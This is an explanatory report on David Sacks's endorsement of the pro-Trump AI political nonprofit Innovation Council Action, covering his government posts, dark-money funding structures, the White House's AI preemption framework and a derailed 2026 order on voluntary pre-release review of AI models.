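# David Sacks's support for the AI political group Innovation Council Action

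## Who are David Sacks and Innovation Council Action?

Innovation Council Action is a political nonprofit that promotes President Donald Trump's policies on artificial intelligence. It launched on 29 March 2026 and planned to spend more than $100 million around the November congressional elections. Its founder, Taylor Budowich, had been a deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House until September 2025. David Sacks, the technology investor who had served as Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, endorsed the group in a statement released with the announcement. News reports of the launch called Sacks a White House AI adviser, but three days earlier Reuters had reported that he was stepping down as czar because his time as a special government employee, a kind of temporary federal official, had run out. He was moving to an advisory council.

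The group planned to back candidates who favor deregulation and to oppose those who want stricter AI rules, according to the Fox News report *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* (Macias, 2026). Much of the dispute is over who gets to regulate AI. Trump wants a single federal framework in place of separate state laws. Under the legal doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law can override state laws on the same subject. For example, if a state required AI developers to publish their safety tests and Congress then passed a law forbidding states to regulate AI models, the state's requirement would lose its force, even if Congress put nothing in its place.

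Birnbaum (2026), in *Group plans $100 million Midterm effort to back Trump AI agenda*, reported for Bloomberg News that Trump had already signed an executive order to help quash state AI safety laws. But an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute, so full preemption needs votes in Congress. This gives both supporters and opponents of preemption a reason to spend money on congressional races. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described industry-backed committees spending on these races to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

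The largest of these efforts was Leading the Future, a network whose funders include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future also wanted rapid development and light regulation, but it supported Democrats as well as Republicans, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that the industry's donations to it had displeased the White House. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* presents Innovation Council Action as the answer to that complaint. The group would rate lawmakers on how far they had supported Trump's AI agenda and use the scorecard to choose whom to help and whom to attack.

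### David Sacks

Sacks came to government from Silicon Valley. He is a former executive of the payments company PayPal, and in 2017 he founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm. He also co-hosts the podcast *All-In*. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, writes that Sacks has long been one of the most vocal opponents of AI regulation.

In early December 2024, President-elect Trump picked Sacks to fill a new post as AI and cryptocurrency czar and to lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (McKenzie, 2024). "Czar" is Washington slang for an official who coordinates policy on one subject across the government. The post's formal title was Special Advisor for AI & Crypto.

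Sacks held the czar's post as a special government employee. The U.S. Code defines this as an officer or employee who performs temporary duties, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any 365 consecutive days. Since 1962, the law has relaxed some restrictions for these employees. *Special Government Employees*, by the Office of Government Ethics, explains that the government cannot get the expertise it needs if experts must give up their private careers for a short period of service.

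The Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006), written for the department's own temporary staff, says that most of the ethics rules apply to special government employees, sometimes in a weaker form. For example, a regular official may not take money from a private party for doing government work, but a special government employee is exempt from that ban. The main conflict-of-interest statute applies to both. It forbids officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances unless they qualify for an exemption or obtain a waiver.

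The days need not be consecutive. According to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, Sacks did not serve his consecutively, which helps explain how an allowance of 130 days could last into a second year.

Trump set up the current version of the advisory council, PCAST, on 23 January 2025. The White House's founding order, *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), allows up to 24 members. They advise the president on science, technology, education and innovation policy, and receive travel expenses but no pay. The co-chairs can ask federal agencies for information, but the order gives the council no power to issue rules. The council will lapse after two years unless the president extends it. Many special government employees sit on advisory committees, but a seat on one does not by itself make someone a special government employee.

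Trump named the first 13 members of PCAST on 25 March 2026, the day before Sacks announced he was leaving the czar's job. Almost all were current or former chief executives of major technology companies (Jacob Taylor, *White House Announces PCAST Members*, 2026). They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Andreessen, the Leading the Future donor. Only one, the physicist John Martinis, was a university scientist, compared with eight of the council's 15 members in Trump's first term. Sacks co-chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser.

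### Taylor Budowich and the group he leads

The fullest account of Budowich's career in Trump's campaigns and the political organizations around them comes from a hostile source, Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. Budowich was a senior adviser to Trump's 2020 campaign and chief of staff to Donald Trump Jr. After Trump lost, Budowich directed more than $200,000 through a nonprofit into advertisements to build the crowd in Washington on 6 January 2021. He later sued to keep his bank records from the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol, but lost. The money turned out to have come from Julie Jenkins Fancelli, an heir to the Publix supermarket fortune.

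In 2022 Budowich founded MAGA Inc., which became the main outside committee supporting Trump's return to office. In March 2024 he and other Trump allies launched a companion nonprofit, Securing American Greatness. He left MAGA Inc. that August to join Trump's campaign, and on 13 November Trump announced that Budowich would be deputy chief of staff for communications and personnel.

The group incorporated in Utah in 2025. Macias reported that it had been raising funds and building a presence in Washington since late that year, well before its public launch. Budowich is its public leader, but a Utah company filing that Hashim reported in November 2026 does not name him. The directors on that filing are Mark Woolway, the president of Craft Ventures; Brian Murray, Craft's chief operating officer; and Chris Applegate, who appears to be a political fundraiser close to Vice President JD Vance. A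 Craft spokesperson told Hashim that the firm is neither a donor to the group nor involved in it, and that employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

The group often calls itself simply "Innovation Council", so it is easily confused with the AI Innovation Council, which James Burnham founded. Burnham is a former general counsel of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and had also worked in the White House and the Justice Department. In its launch announcement of 23 July 2025, the AI Innovation Council (2025) called itself an independent forum for promoting "America First" AI, and Burnham quoted Trump's policy on AI dominance with approval. Both organizations date from 2025 and have similar politics, but Burnham's announcement doesn't mention Budowich, Sacks or any plan to spend money on elections. The $100 million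 pledge and Sacks's endorsement concern only Budowich's group.

### How the group's legal form hides its donors

Innovation Council Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of tax-exempt advocacy organization. It may try to influence elections as long as that is not most of its work. It does not have to report its donors, and Budowich told Bloomberg that he did not plan to name them. According to Transformer, the group also does not have to disclose how much it has raised and spent until it files an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service.

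A nonprofit that buys advertisements in a federal race must disclose the spending to the Federal Election Commission, the agency that collects campaign-finance reports. If it gives the money to a political committee instead, the committee must report the gift.

That committee is often a super PAC. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* and related rulings struck down limits on election spending that is independent of candidates and parties. The courts reasoned that money a candidate never controls poses no risk of corruption. The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of those rulings, doubts this because super PACs and politicians work together so closely. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates, but it may not give money to them directly. It must report its donors, but those reports don't necessarily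 reveal the original source of the money, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

The gap arises because a super PAC's donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors private. People call this kind of election spending "dark money". The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which argues for tighter disclosure rules, uses the term for groups that spend on elections without revealing where the money came from.

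Budowich's earlier nonprofit, Securing American Greatness, took in $275 million in 2024 through 97 donations ranging from $2,500 to $35 million, according to Allison in *Trump's dark money group started 2025 with $84 million war chest*. It did not have to disclose its donors.

On 22 October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election, the nonprofit gave $52.6 million to MAGA Inc. Four days earlier, MAGA Inc. had received another $9.4 million from a smaller super PAC that the nonprofit wholly funded. Moore (2024) traced both payments in *Trump Got Last-Minute ‘Dark Money’ Injection*. MAGA Inc. had held $31 million on 16 October. Between 18 October and Election Day, it spent more than $99 million on television advertisements, text messages and billboards. The television advertisements attacked Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, over immigration and prices. Donations mix in the committee's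 account, so nobody can match one donor's money to a particular advertisement. But MAGA Inc.'s existing funds could not have covered the campaign, and the nonprofit supplied most of the new money.

MAGA Inc. reported the large gift, as the law requires, but the report showed only the name Securing American Greatness, not who was behind it. The payments came after the last disclosure deadline before the vote, so even the name was disclosed too late to be useful to voters.

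Issue One's *Three previously unknown donors gave $26 million to Trump-aligned dark money group* later identified three donors from tax filings, who together gave about a tenth of what the nonprofit raised in 2024. Two of them, the American Prosperity Alliance and MAGA Action Inc., gave nearly $25 million of the $26.7 million and are themselves 501(c)(4) groups with undisclosed donors. Budowich also founded MAGA Action. The third, the Bitcoin Advocacy Project, gave $2 million. The only other known donor is the telecommunications company Qualcomm, which voluntarily disclosed giving $1 million.

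Democrats also fund super PACs with dark money, and in 2024 they did so more than Republicans. Moore put the dark money behind super PACs supporting Harris at nearly $200 million by late October, compared with about $23 million on Trump's side, not counting the late gifts that came to light afterward. At the end of the 2026 campaign, a nonprofit only weeks old gave at least $26 million to a group of Democratic super PACs, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026).

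Groups that want more AI regulation do this too. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety and transparency, gave nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in a single quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). One donor, the AI company Anthropic, is publicly known to have given Public First Action $20 million.

Innovation Council Action has the same legal form as Securing American Greatness and is fronted by the same man, so it could have moved money in the same way, though Transformer had found no record of it doing so by June 2026. Its total receipts are harder to check because, as Allison notes, political nonprofits publish detailed accounts of an election year only about a year after the vote. On that timetable, the group's 2026 figures would appear in late 2027, and it never has to publish its donors' names.

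## What did Sacks do for the group, and what post did he hold?

Sacks's only public act for the group was a two-sentence statement welcoming its launch. By then he had stepped down as AI czar but still co-chaired Trump's science and technology council. Several of the first news reports described him as if he were still the czar. The New York Times reported that the group grew out of conversations he had with Budowich in 2025, and two executives from his investment firm later appeared on its board.

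### How the group began

Hoodline's *D.C. Power Players Plot $100 Million War Chest For Trump’s AI Agenda* (2026) places those conversations in the summer of 2025, summarizing The New York Times's *New Political Group to Push Trump’s A.I. Agenda in Midterms* (2026). Budowich did not leave the White House until September, so both men were probably working for Trump when they talked. Hoodline covers the conversations in one sentence and doesn't say who proposed the group, what Sacks offered to do for it or whether anyone discussed money.

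In August 2025, the donors behind Leading the Future launched their super PAC with more than $100 million in commitments. A White House official complained in NBC News' *'Slap in the face'* that October that they had not consulted the White House first. Sacks and Budowich may have been reacting to this rival if they talked in late August, but if they talked in June, their idea came first.

The official objected to Leading the Future's plan to support AI-friendly candidates of both parties. Democrats needed to flip only three seats to take the House, where they could slow Trump's agenda and investigate him. One of the super PAC's two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. The other, Zac Moffatt, runs a Republican consulting firm. The official told NBC News that donors "should think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump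 world" and said the White House was monitoring who was involved. A second person familiar with the White House's thinking called the project "a slap in the face". NBC News named neither person, and its story doesn't connect Sacks with the warning.

Leading the Future kept supporting both parties. By mid-March 2026 it had spent around $2.9 million supporting Republicans and $2.5 million supporting Democrats, according to Popular Information, and $2.3 million attacking Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York. It also pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, become governor of Florida, reportedly to improve its standing with the White House. Trump doesn't seem to have held their support for the group against all its donors, since he put Andreessen on the council that Sacks co-chairs.

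Popular Information and Transformer both describe Innovation Council Action as a response to the White House's complaint, and the timing is consistent with that. The warning appeared in October, a month after Budowich left the White House. That same month, Charles Gantt, the treasurer of MAGA Inc., became treasurer of a new committee called Innovation Council PAC, though a spokesperson for Innovation Council Action later told Transformer that the group's spending plans were never tied to that committee. Donors who wanted to help the industry without offending the president now had a group to give to, run by Budowich, who had just left the president's staff.

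### The dispute over his 130 days

While the group was taking shape, some members of Congress were asking whether Sacks had exceeded the 130-day limit on special government employees. Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Melanie Stansbury and six colleagues wrote to him about the limit on 17 September 2025 (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025).

Sacks had started work on or around 20 January. The lawmakers calculated that he would have reached his 130th day on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day, or on 25 July if he had worked only on business days. They were writing on the administration's 167th business day. To still be within the limit, Sacks would have to have done no government work at weekends and none on at least 37 of those business days, or more than one in five.

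The lawmakers quoted a July 2025 report in The San Francisco Standard, in which Craft Ventures said that Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said that he counted only the days he worked as the AI and crypto czar.

Whether that is enough depends on which days count. Under guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, which the lawmakers cited, a day counts if the official is paid for it or performs more than minimal tasks, wherever he is. Suppose Sacks spent a day at Craft's offices in California but took an hour-long call with White House staff about chip exports. That would probably count as a day of government service, even though he spent most of it on private business. The lawmakers therefore asked whether he had taken meetings or answered emails for the White House while away from Washington.

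Another possible gap in the White House's explanation is that Sacks also led PCAST, so counting only his work "as the AI and crypto czar" might leave out days he spent on PCAST business. The lawmakers seem to have noticed this, because they asked for a list, by 1 October, of every day he had worked for the administration as special adviser "or in any other capacity".

The count mattered because Sacks's temporary status let him remain a general partner at Craft and draw private pay while he made policy. The lawmakers argued that if he had passed 130 days, he was keeping the benefits of a temporary post without meeting its main condition. They also cited a report that a White House colleague said Sacks had "no intention of leaving".

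Six months later Sacks said that his time was up. He may have only then reached the limit, 14 months after starting. The cap applies to any period of 365 days, so by late March 2026 his work in the first weeks of 2025 no longer counted against it. But 130 days a year is two and a half days a week, so if the official count is right, Sacks ran national policy on both AI and cryptocurrency on about half of a normal working schedule. He may have done so, but the reports of his departure do not list the days he worked, so outsiders cannot use them to check the count.

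### The posts he held in March 2026

Sacks had two titles for most of his time in government, because Trump had also picked him to lead PCAST, as Fortune (2024) reported. Warren addressed him as the council's chair in an earlier letter, in March 2025. In December 2025 an AFP news agency story carried by SpaceDaily described him as officially the council's chair, though people in the White House called him the AI and crypto "tsar". In March 2026 he lost the more powerful of the two posts and kept the council post he already held, which he now shared with Kratsios.

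Trump also waited 14 months after creating the council to appoint its first members. He announced them on 25 March in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that day that "White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks" would co-chair the council.

Reports that week conflicted on whether Sacks would remain czar. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* quoted a senior adviser to the president as saying that "David will always be his crypto and AI czar" and reported that the council would let him advise on a broader range of technology. On 26 March Sacks told Bloomberg Television that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, and Bose wrote for Reuters that he was stepping down. An administration official then confirmed to The Daily Signal, a conservative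 news site, that he would no longer serve as czar.

The adviser may have meant the remark as a compliment more than a description of Sacks's duties. Sacks's own account deserves more weight because it came later and an official backed it up. When he endorsed the group on 29 March, he was no longer czar but was still a co-chair of PCAST.

A co-chair can recommend policy but can't make it, and this council's recommendations have often failed to change policy. *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026), a TechCrunch article, notes that the council under Barack Obama wrote 36 reports in eight years, two of which led to concrete policy changes. One of the two opened the market for over-the-counter hearing aids. Trump's first-term council took nearly three years to name its first members and produced a handful of reports. Sacks presented the change more favorably, saying that he could now make recommendations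 on technology beyond AI and would keep helping to advance the AI framework the White House had released the week before.

It is less clear whether Sacks was still a government employee of any kind on 29 March, because his seat on the council does not establish whether he was. If he held the seat as a special government employee, each day he worked for the council would presumably count against the allowance of days he had just said was used up. Neither Bose nor The Daily Signal reported how the White House had dealt with this. His employment status affects whether the Hatch Act, the federal law that limits officials' political activity, applied to him when he endorsed the group.

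Sacks still had access to Trump without the title of AI czar. In May, when he held only the council post, he telephoned the president and helped stop an executive order on AI, according to Fortune (2026). But in June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that he was stepping back from the daily work and that influence was shifting to a broader group of officials. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his new AI czar. Clayton would also lead a White House body called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026).

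### The statement of 29 March

In his statement, which Birnbaum quoted, Sacks predicted that the group would play "a critical role in advancing the innovation agenda" of President Trump "and this administration". He added, "We welcome its support at this important juncture."

Sacks did not explain who "we" were, but he probably meant the administration. He had just said that the group would advance the administration's agenda, and people normally welcome support they are receiving. A few days earlier, he had also plainly used "we" as a member of Trump's team. "We've accomplished a lot in the first year", he told Fox Business, and added that the president wanted to keep up the pace and that "we" would do so.

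Sacks could also have used "we" to mean the wider circle of investors and officials who share his views on AI, or he may have approved the wording before 26 March, when he was still czar and had good reason to write "we". But the statement came out on 29 March, when he no longer held an office that clearly entitled him to speak for the administration on AI policy, and the wording made it sound as if he did.

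This would have mattered most to donors. In October a White House official had said that Leading the Future would not have "the blessing of the president or his team". In March The New York Times reported that Innovation Council Action had "the blessing of David Sacks, a White House official". A technology executive who had read both stories could easily have concluded that Innovation Council Action was the safer group to fund. A purely personal endorsement from Sacks would also have had some influence, because he knew these donors. He had helped Trump raise money from the technology industry in 2024 and hosted a fundraiser at his home in San Francisco.

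The "important juncture" could have meant either the White House's framework for a national AI law, published on 20 March, or the midterm elections, which were seven months away. The group planned to spend part of its $100 million advocating for the framework. It also planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda, so it saw the framework and the elections as parts of one campaign.

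Sacks's two sentences accompanied an announcement that the group would spend at least $100 million in an election year. He did not mention the elections, name a candidate, ask anyone for money or claim any part in founding the group, and read alone, the sentences could refer to a think tank. If the account of the summer conversations is right, he had known about the project for months by then.

### How reporters described him

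News organizations disagreed about what Sacks's job was and also about how close he was to the group.

| Report | Date in 2026 | Sacks's position | His link to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macias, Fox News | 29 March | "White House AI advisor" | "championed by" him |
| The New York Times | 29 March | "a White House official" | has his "blessing" |
| Birnbaum, Bloomberg News | 30 March | "an AI adviser to the president" | has his "backing" |
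| Hoodline | 30 March | "outgoing AI and crypto adviser" | "backed by" him |
| Popular Information | End of March | "recently stepped down as Trump’s AI czar" | has his "endorsement" |
| Axios | 16 April | "White House adviser" | "backed by" him |

Birnbaum's description is easy to defend, because a co-chair of PCAST does advise the president. "A White House official" is the hardest to defend, because the administration had confirmed that Sacks was leaving his White House job. Popular Information reported his departure most plainly. Neither Macias nor Birnbaum mentioned it, so their readers would reasonably have concluded that a serving White House adviser on AI had publicly backed an election-spending group. Macias's article also linked to the earlier Fox story under a headline saying that Trump was expanding Sacks's AI and crypto role, which may have caused the error.

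The headline of a September 2026 CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, still called Sacks a "top Trump adviser on AI".

The words used for Sacks's link to the group imply different things. "Backed" can mean that someone gave money, and none of these reports offers evidence that Sacks did. "Championed" suggests continuing work on the group's behalf, but his only public act for it had been to issue the statement. If the group did grow out of his talks with Budowich, "endorsement" understates his part, because people usually endorse things that someone else has thought of.

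### The Utah filing

The strongest evidence of a closer tie appeared on 6 November 2026, three days after the midterms, when Hashim reported on the company filing in Utah. Two of the group's three directors, Mark Woolway and Brian Murray, are senior executives at Craft. Because directors of a nonprofit corporation ordinarily govern it by majority vote, these two colleagues of Sacks could, on paper, decide what the group did even if the third director disagreed. Budowich was not a director.

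The third director, Chris Applegate, appears to be the founder of GrigsbyApplegate, a political consulting and fundraising firm. In 2022 JD Vance named him as a member of his finance team, and by April 2026 Applegate was overseeing the vice president's relationships with donors, according to The New York Times. Sacks is also close to Vance, which makes Sacks an obvious link between the three directors. But people who raise money for Republicans in the technology industry tend to know one another, so the group might have ended up with a similar board without his help.

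Craft denied that the firm was a donor or involved, but the denial does not address whether Sacks personally gave money or advice, or whether Woolway or Murray gave their own money. The group and the White House did not respond to Hashim's questions.

The filing also doesn't reliably show who was in charge when Sacks endorsed the group. Transformer found that Charles Gantt, the MAGA Inc. treasurer, was one of the group's officers and directors at the end of April 2026, but he is not among the three directors on the later filing. The board therefore changed after the launch, and the Craft executives may have joined it only then.

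No public record shows that Sacks paid for any of the group's work. This is only weak evidence that he didn't, because the group keeps its donors secret.

Other, indirect signs also suggest that he had influence over the group. Its social media accounts regularly post videos of him. In the fall of 2026, when AI companies called on the government to coordinate a slowdown, Sacks warned of "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to their own advantage, and the group repeated the argument. An organization that agreed with him could do all of this without instructions. Hashim calls the filing the clearest sign yet of Sacks's ties to the group, but it does not show that he chose the directors or told them what to do.

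## How closely did the group's aims match the administration's AI policy?

The group's stated aims closely matched the administration's published AI policy on state laws, data centers and competition with China, but matched it less closely on the risks of AI. On web pages it later took down, the group called worries about jobs, energy use and safety "hoaxes", while the White House was asking Congress to respond to versions of all three. The policy changed during 2026. Sacks had lobbied against an order on reviewing new AI models, and Trump signed a weaker version in June. In September, Trump used language close to Sacks's to reject calls for a slowdown.

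### The policy documents and Sacks's part in them

According to *AI on the Prize*, a summary by the law firm Brownstein, Trump issued an order on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, that revoked President Biden's AI order and required Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser to write a new national AI plan.

America's AI Action Plan, published that July, had three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Sacks shared formal responsibility for it, but a House Science Committee (2026) background paper for a hearing on the plan credited Kratsios's office with leading the work.

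Sacks's influence is easier to see in the ideas behind the plan. The free-market R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* explains the administration's thinking by quoting him: "We've got to let the private sector cook." He had also complained about "woke AI" since early 2024, when Google's image generator drew America's Founding Fathers as Black, Latino and Native American men. By the time the plan came out, Fortune (2025) reported, Elon Musk, Andreessen, Vance and Republican lawmakers had taken up the complaint, and the administration was acting on it.

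In his order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump gave the commerce secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. States with laws identified as onerous would lose some federal broadband money. Agencies would also consider withholding other grants unless a state promised not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.

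Trump singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", saying it might force AI models to produce false results. If the commerce secretary listed that law, Colorado could face a federal lawsuit and lose part of its broadband funding before any vote in Congress.

The order gave Sacks, as special adviser, a role in all six sections that assign work to officials. In five, other officials had to consult him. In the sixth, Trump told Sacks and Kratsios to write a proposal for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

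The White House released that proposal on 20 March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is a list of recommendations to Congress and has no legal force. Of the four documents, it is the one Sacks was most clearly responsible for. Nine days after its release, he endorsed Innovation Council Action, which planned to campaign for it.

### What "deregulation" would remove and add

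According to reports of the launch, the group would back candidates who favor deregulation. Deregulation is only part of the White House's AI framework, which also asks Congress for some new rules.

| Kind of rule | What the White House asked Congress to do |
|---|---|
| State rules on how companies develop AI | Ban them |
| State penalties for developers when someone else breaks the law with their model | Ban them |
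| State limits on using AI for things that are lawful without it | Ban those that are unduly burdensome |
| General state laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection | Leave them in place |
| State zoning of data centers, and rules for a state's own use of AI | Leave them in place |
| Federal permits for data centers and their power supply | Make them faster |
| Age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use | Add them |
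| Features on those services that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm | Require them |
| Protection of household electricity customers from data center costs | Ensure it |
| Protection against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness | Consider adding it |

Under this plan, a state would lose any safety rules it had made for AI developers. It could still prosecute someone who used a chatbot to run a scam, because its fraud law applies to everyone.

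Congress would not replace the lost safety rules with federal ones. The White House asked that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand the most advanced models and plan for their dangers, partly by consulting the developers. It did not ask Congress to make developers test anything. It also opposed a new federal AI regulator, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards. "Deregulation" is therefore accurate for the companies that build the most powerful models, although a company that runs a chatbot popular with teenagers could end up with more federal rules than before.

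The framework also seems to protect fewer state laws than Trump's December order promised. In December, Trump told Sacks and Kratsios not to propose overriding lawful state AI laws on child safety. In March, the White House said that states should keep their "generally applicable" laws protecting children, and gave bans on child sexual abuse material as an example. The December wording clearly covers a state law that requires chatbots to stop role-playing with a child who mentions suicide. The March wording may not, because such a law applies only to AI. A sympathetic reader could take another passage, which mentions "particular laws to protect children", to include such a law, but a state legislator would still have had reason to worry.

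The White House put the popular parts first in its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026). It listed six objectives, starting with child safety, and did not include preemption among them. It then added that the framework could succeed only if it applied uniformly across the country.

### Where the group agreed with the White House and where it went further

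The group's aims matched the administration's policy most closely on preemption, since The New York Times described the guidelines the group would promote as an attempt to block state laws regulating AI. Budowich told Fox News that Trump "built the framework" and that the group existed so the president would not have to fight for it alone. The agreement is unsurprising because much of what the group first published was the administration's own work. Popular Information found that the group's website was sparse and carried materials made by the Trump White House.

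The group also followed the administration on data centers and China. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* lists faster data center construction and staying ahead of China among the efforts the group would promote. Budowich said America would win the AI race against China, "period".

But people who want to beat China disagree on whether the United States should sell it advanced chips. Sales could keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, or help them build better AI. The group does not appear to have taken a public position. The March framework doesn't mention chip exports, perhaps because the Commerce Department can control them without a new law. The group posts videos of Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, but Hashim describes him there as one of several skeptics of AI regulation, which is a separate issue from exports.

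The group disagreed with the administration most clearly in pages it withdrew, where it called concerns about AI taking jobs, data centers' energy use and AI safety "hoaxes". Popular Information found the pages through Bing, which had indexed them before they went offline.

The White House had taken a milder position on each subject. It asked Congress to expand federal studies of how AI was changing people's work and to make sure that data centers did not raise household electricity bills. On safety, it wanted the government to understand the national security risks of advanced models. It acknowledged in its summary that some Americans were uncertain how AI would affect their children's wellbeing and their electricity bills. A candidate who repeated the withdrawn pages would have told voters not to worry about problems the president was promising to fix.

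Nobody has explained why the pages came down. They may have been drafts that the group never meant to publish, or someone may have noticed that they conflicted with the framework. Either way, the pages are weak evidence of the group's settled policy, though better evidence of what someone working on its website thought the message should be.

The group's public position on safety testing was more general. Hashim quotes its aim of "eliminating red tape" to enable American innovation. A mandatory test before release would presumably count as red tape, but it is less clear whether a voluntary one would, a question that became important in May.

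### The scorecard

The group planned to score each lawmaker on support for Trump's agenda. News reports differ on how far that work had progressed. Fox News reported on 29 March that the group had already developed its scorecard. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by ArcaMax, that the group was still compiling scorecards. In mid-April, Axios still described the scorecard as something the group planned to use.

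The group does not appear to have published a scorecard or the criteria for one. In mid-June, Transformer could find no election spending by the group, so there was also no sign that it was using scores to direct its spending.

Votes in Congress would have been a poor basis for the scores. The main test of preemption so far came in the summer of 2025, when Republicans tried to put a ten-year pause on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The pause passed the House but failed in the Senate, the R Street Institute recounts. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes preemption.

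If the group had counted the Senate vote, it would have had to mark down nearly every Republican senator. Counting the House vote could have given credit to Republicans who disliked the pause, because it was one provision in an enormous bill that they might have supported for the tax cuts. The group would have needed other evidence, such as public statements or the bills a member had sponsored, and some other way to judge challengers who had never served in Congress.

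Suppose a House Republican agrees with Trump on data centers, China, "woke AI" and avoiding a new federal regulator, but opposes preemption because her state has just passed a law on chatbots and children. If the group weighted all five issues equally, she would score 80% and might get its help. If preemption counted for half the total, she would score 50%, and the group might treat her as an opponent. The weights would therefore determine whether the scorecard measured support for Trump's agenda in general or for preemption in particular.

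Her district would matter too. In a safe Republican seat, the group could back a primary challenger and expect a more cooperative Republican to win in November. In a close seat, attacking her could help elect a Democrat and endanger the narrow Republican majority, which a group founded to support the president could hardly want. Its threat was therefore most credible in safe seats, before the primaries. But Transformer noted in June that the promised money had not arrived in time for the fiercest primary fights.

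Budowich clearly wanted lawmakers to take the threat seriously. He told Fox News that the group would back policymakers who stood with the president and "hold accountable the ones who don't". A scorecard can have some effect without any spending if lawmakers expect money to follow, but by summer they had less reason to expect it.

### Republicans who disagreed

Nearly all Republican senators voted against the pause, but the vote probably overstates their opposition, because those who supported the pause had little reason to vote for it once it was certain to fail. A ten-year pause without federal rules is also harder to defend than the March framework, which at least offered some protections for children.

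Republicans who accepted a national law still disagreed about what it should contain. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft called the "Trump America AI Act" two days before the White House released its framework. The law firm Alston & Bird found that her draft broadly reflected the same priorities as the framework but differed on copyright and on the liability of AI developers. She also wanted to repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. It's hard to guess what score the group would have given her, because her bill carried Trump's name but departed from his proposals.

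Some of Trump's most committed supporters wanted to go much further in regulating AI. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that in May Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and more than 60 other figures in the MAGA movement urged him to require testing of advanced AI models. They attribute the request to the movement's deep suspicion of Silicon Valley. Bannon's side could claim to be as loyal to Trump as Budowich, which undercut the idea that loyalty to the president meant supporting light regulation of AI.

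Groups that favor more regulation tried to build on this. In July, Public First Action, a safety group that Anthropic helps fund, announced a $15 million project to win Republicans and conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The Senate vote and Bannon's appeal came before that project began, though opponents could fairly call some of the later conservative support for safeguards the product of a well-funded campaign.

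### The May order and Sacks's phone call

In April 2026, less than a month after the group launched, Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with unprecedented abilities in cyber operations. Until then, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the White House had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. After Mythos, officials began drafting an order on how the government should examine such models before release.

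Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a leaked draft that mostly concerned the government's own computer defenses. Under one section, agencies would design a voluntary review of new AI models. A developer could ask whether its model was powerful enough to qualify under a threshold based on classified tests led by the National Security Agency. The developer could then give the government and selected partners access to the model before its public release, so that they could find and fix software weaknesses that attackers might exploit. The review window was 90 days. The draft expressly ruled out any mandatory license or permit.

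Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, some of whom were already flying to Washington. About three hours before the ceremony, the White House called it off. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, and one official said that Sacks "derailed it".

Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice and slow American companies while China caught up. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but took some of these concerns seriously. A company that joined the review would release its model later than a rival that did not, and the government might lack the staff to examine every new model in time. A voluntary program can also become the template for a mandatory one. Still, they thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks and pointed out that the order already included an explicit disclaimer to address the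 fear of licensing.

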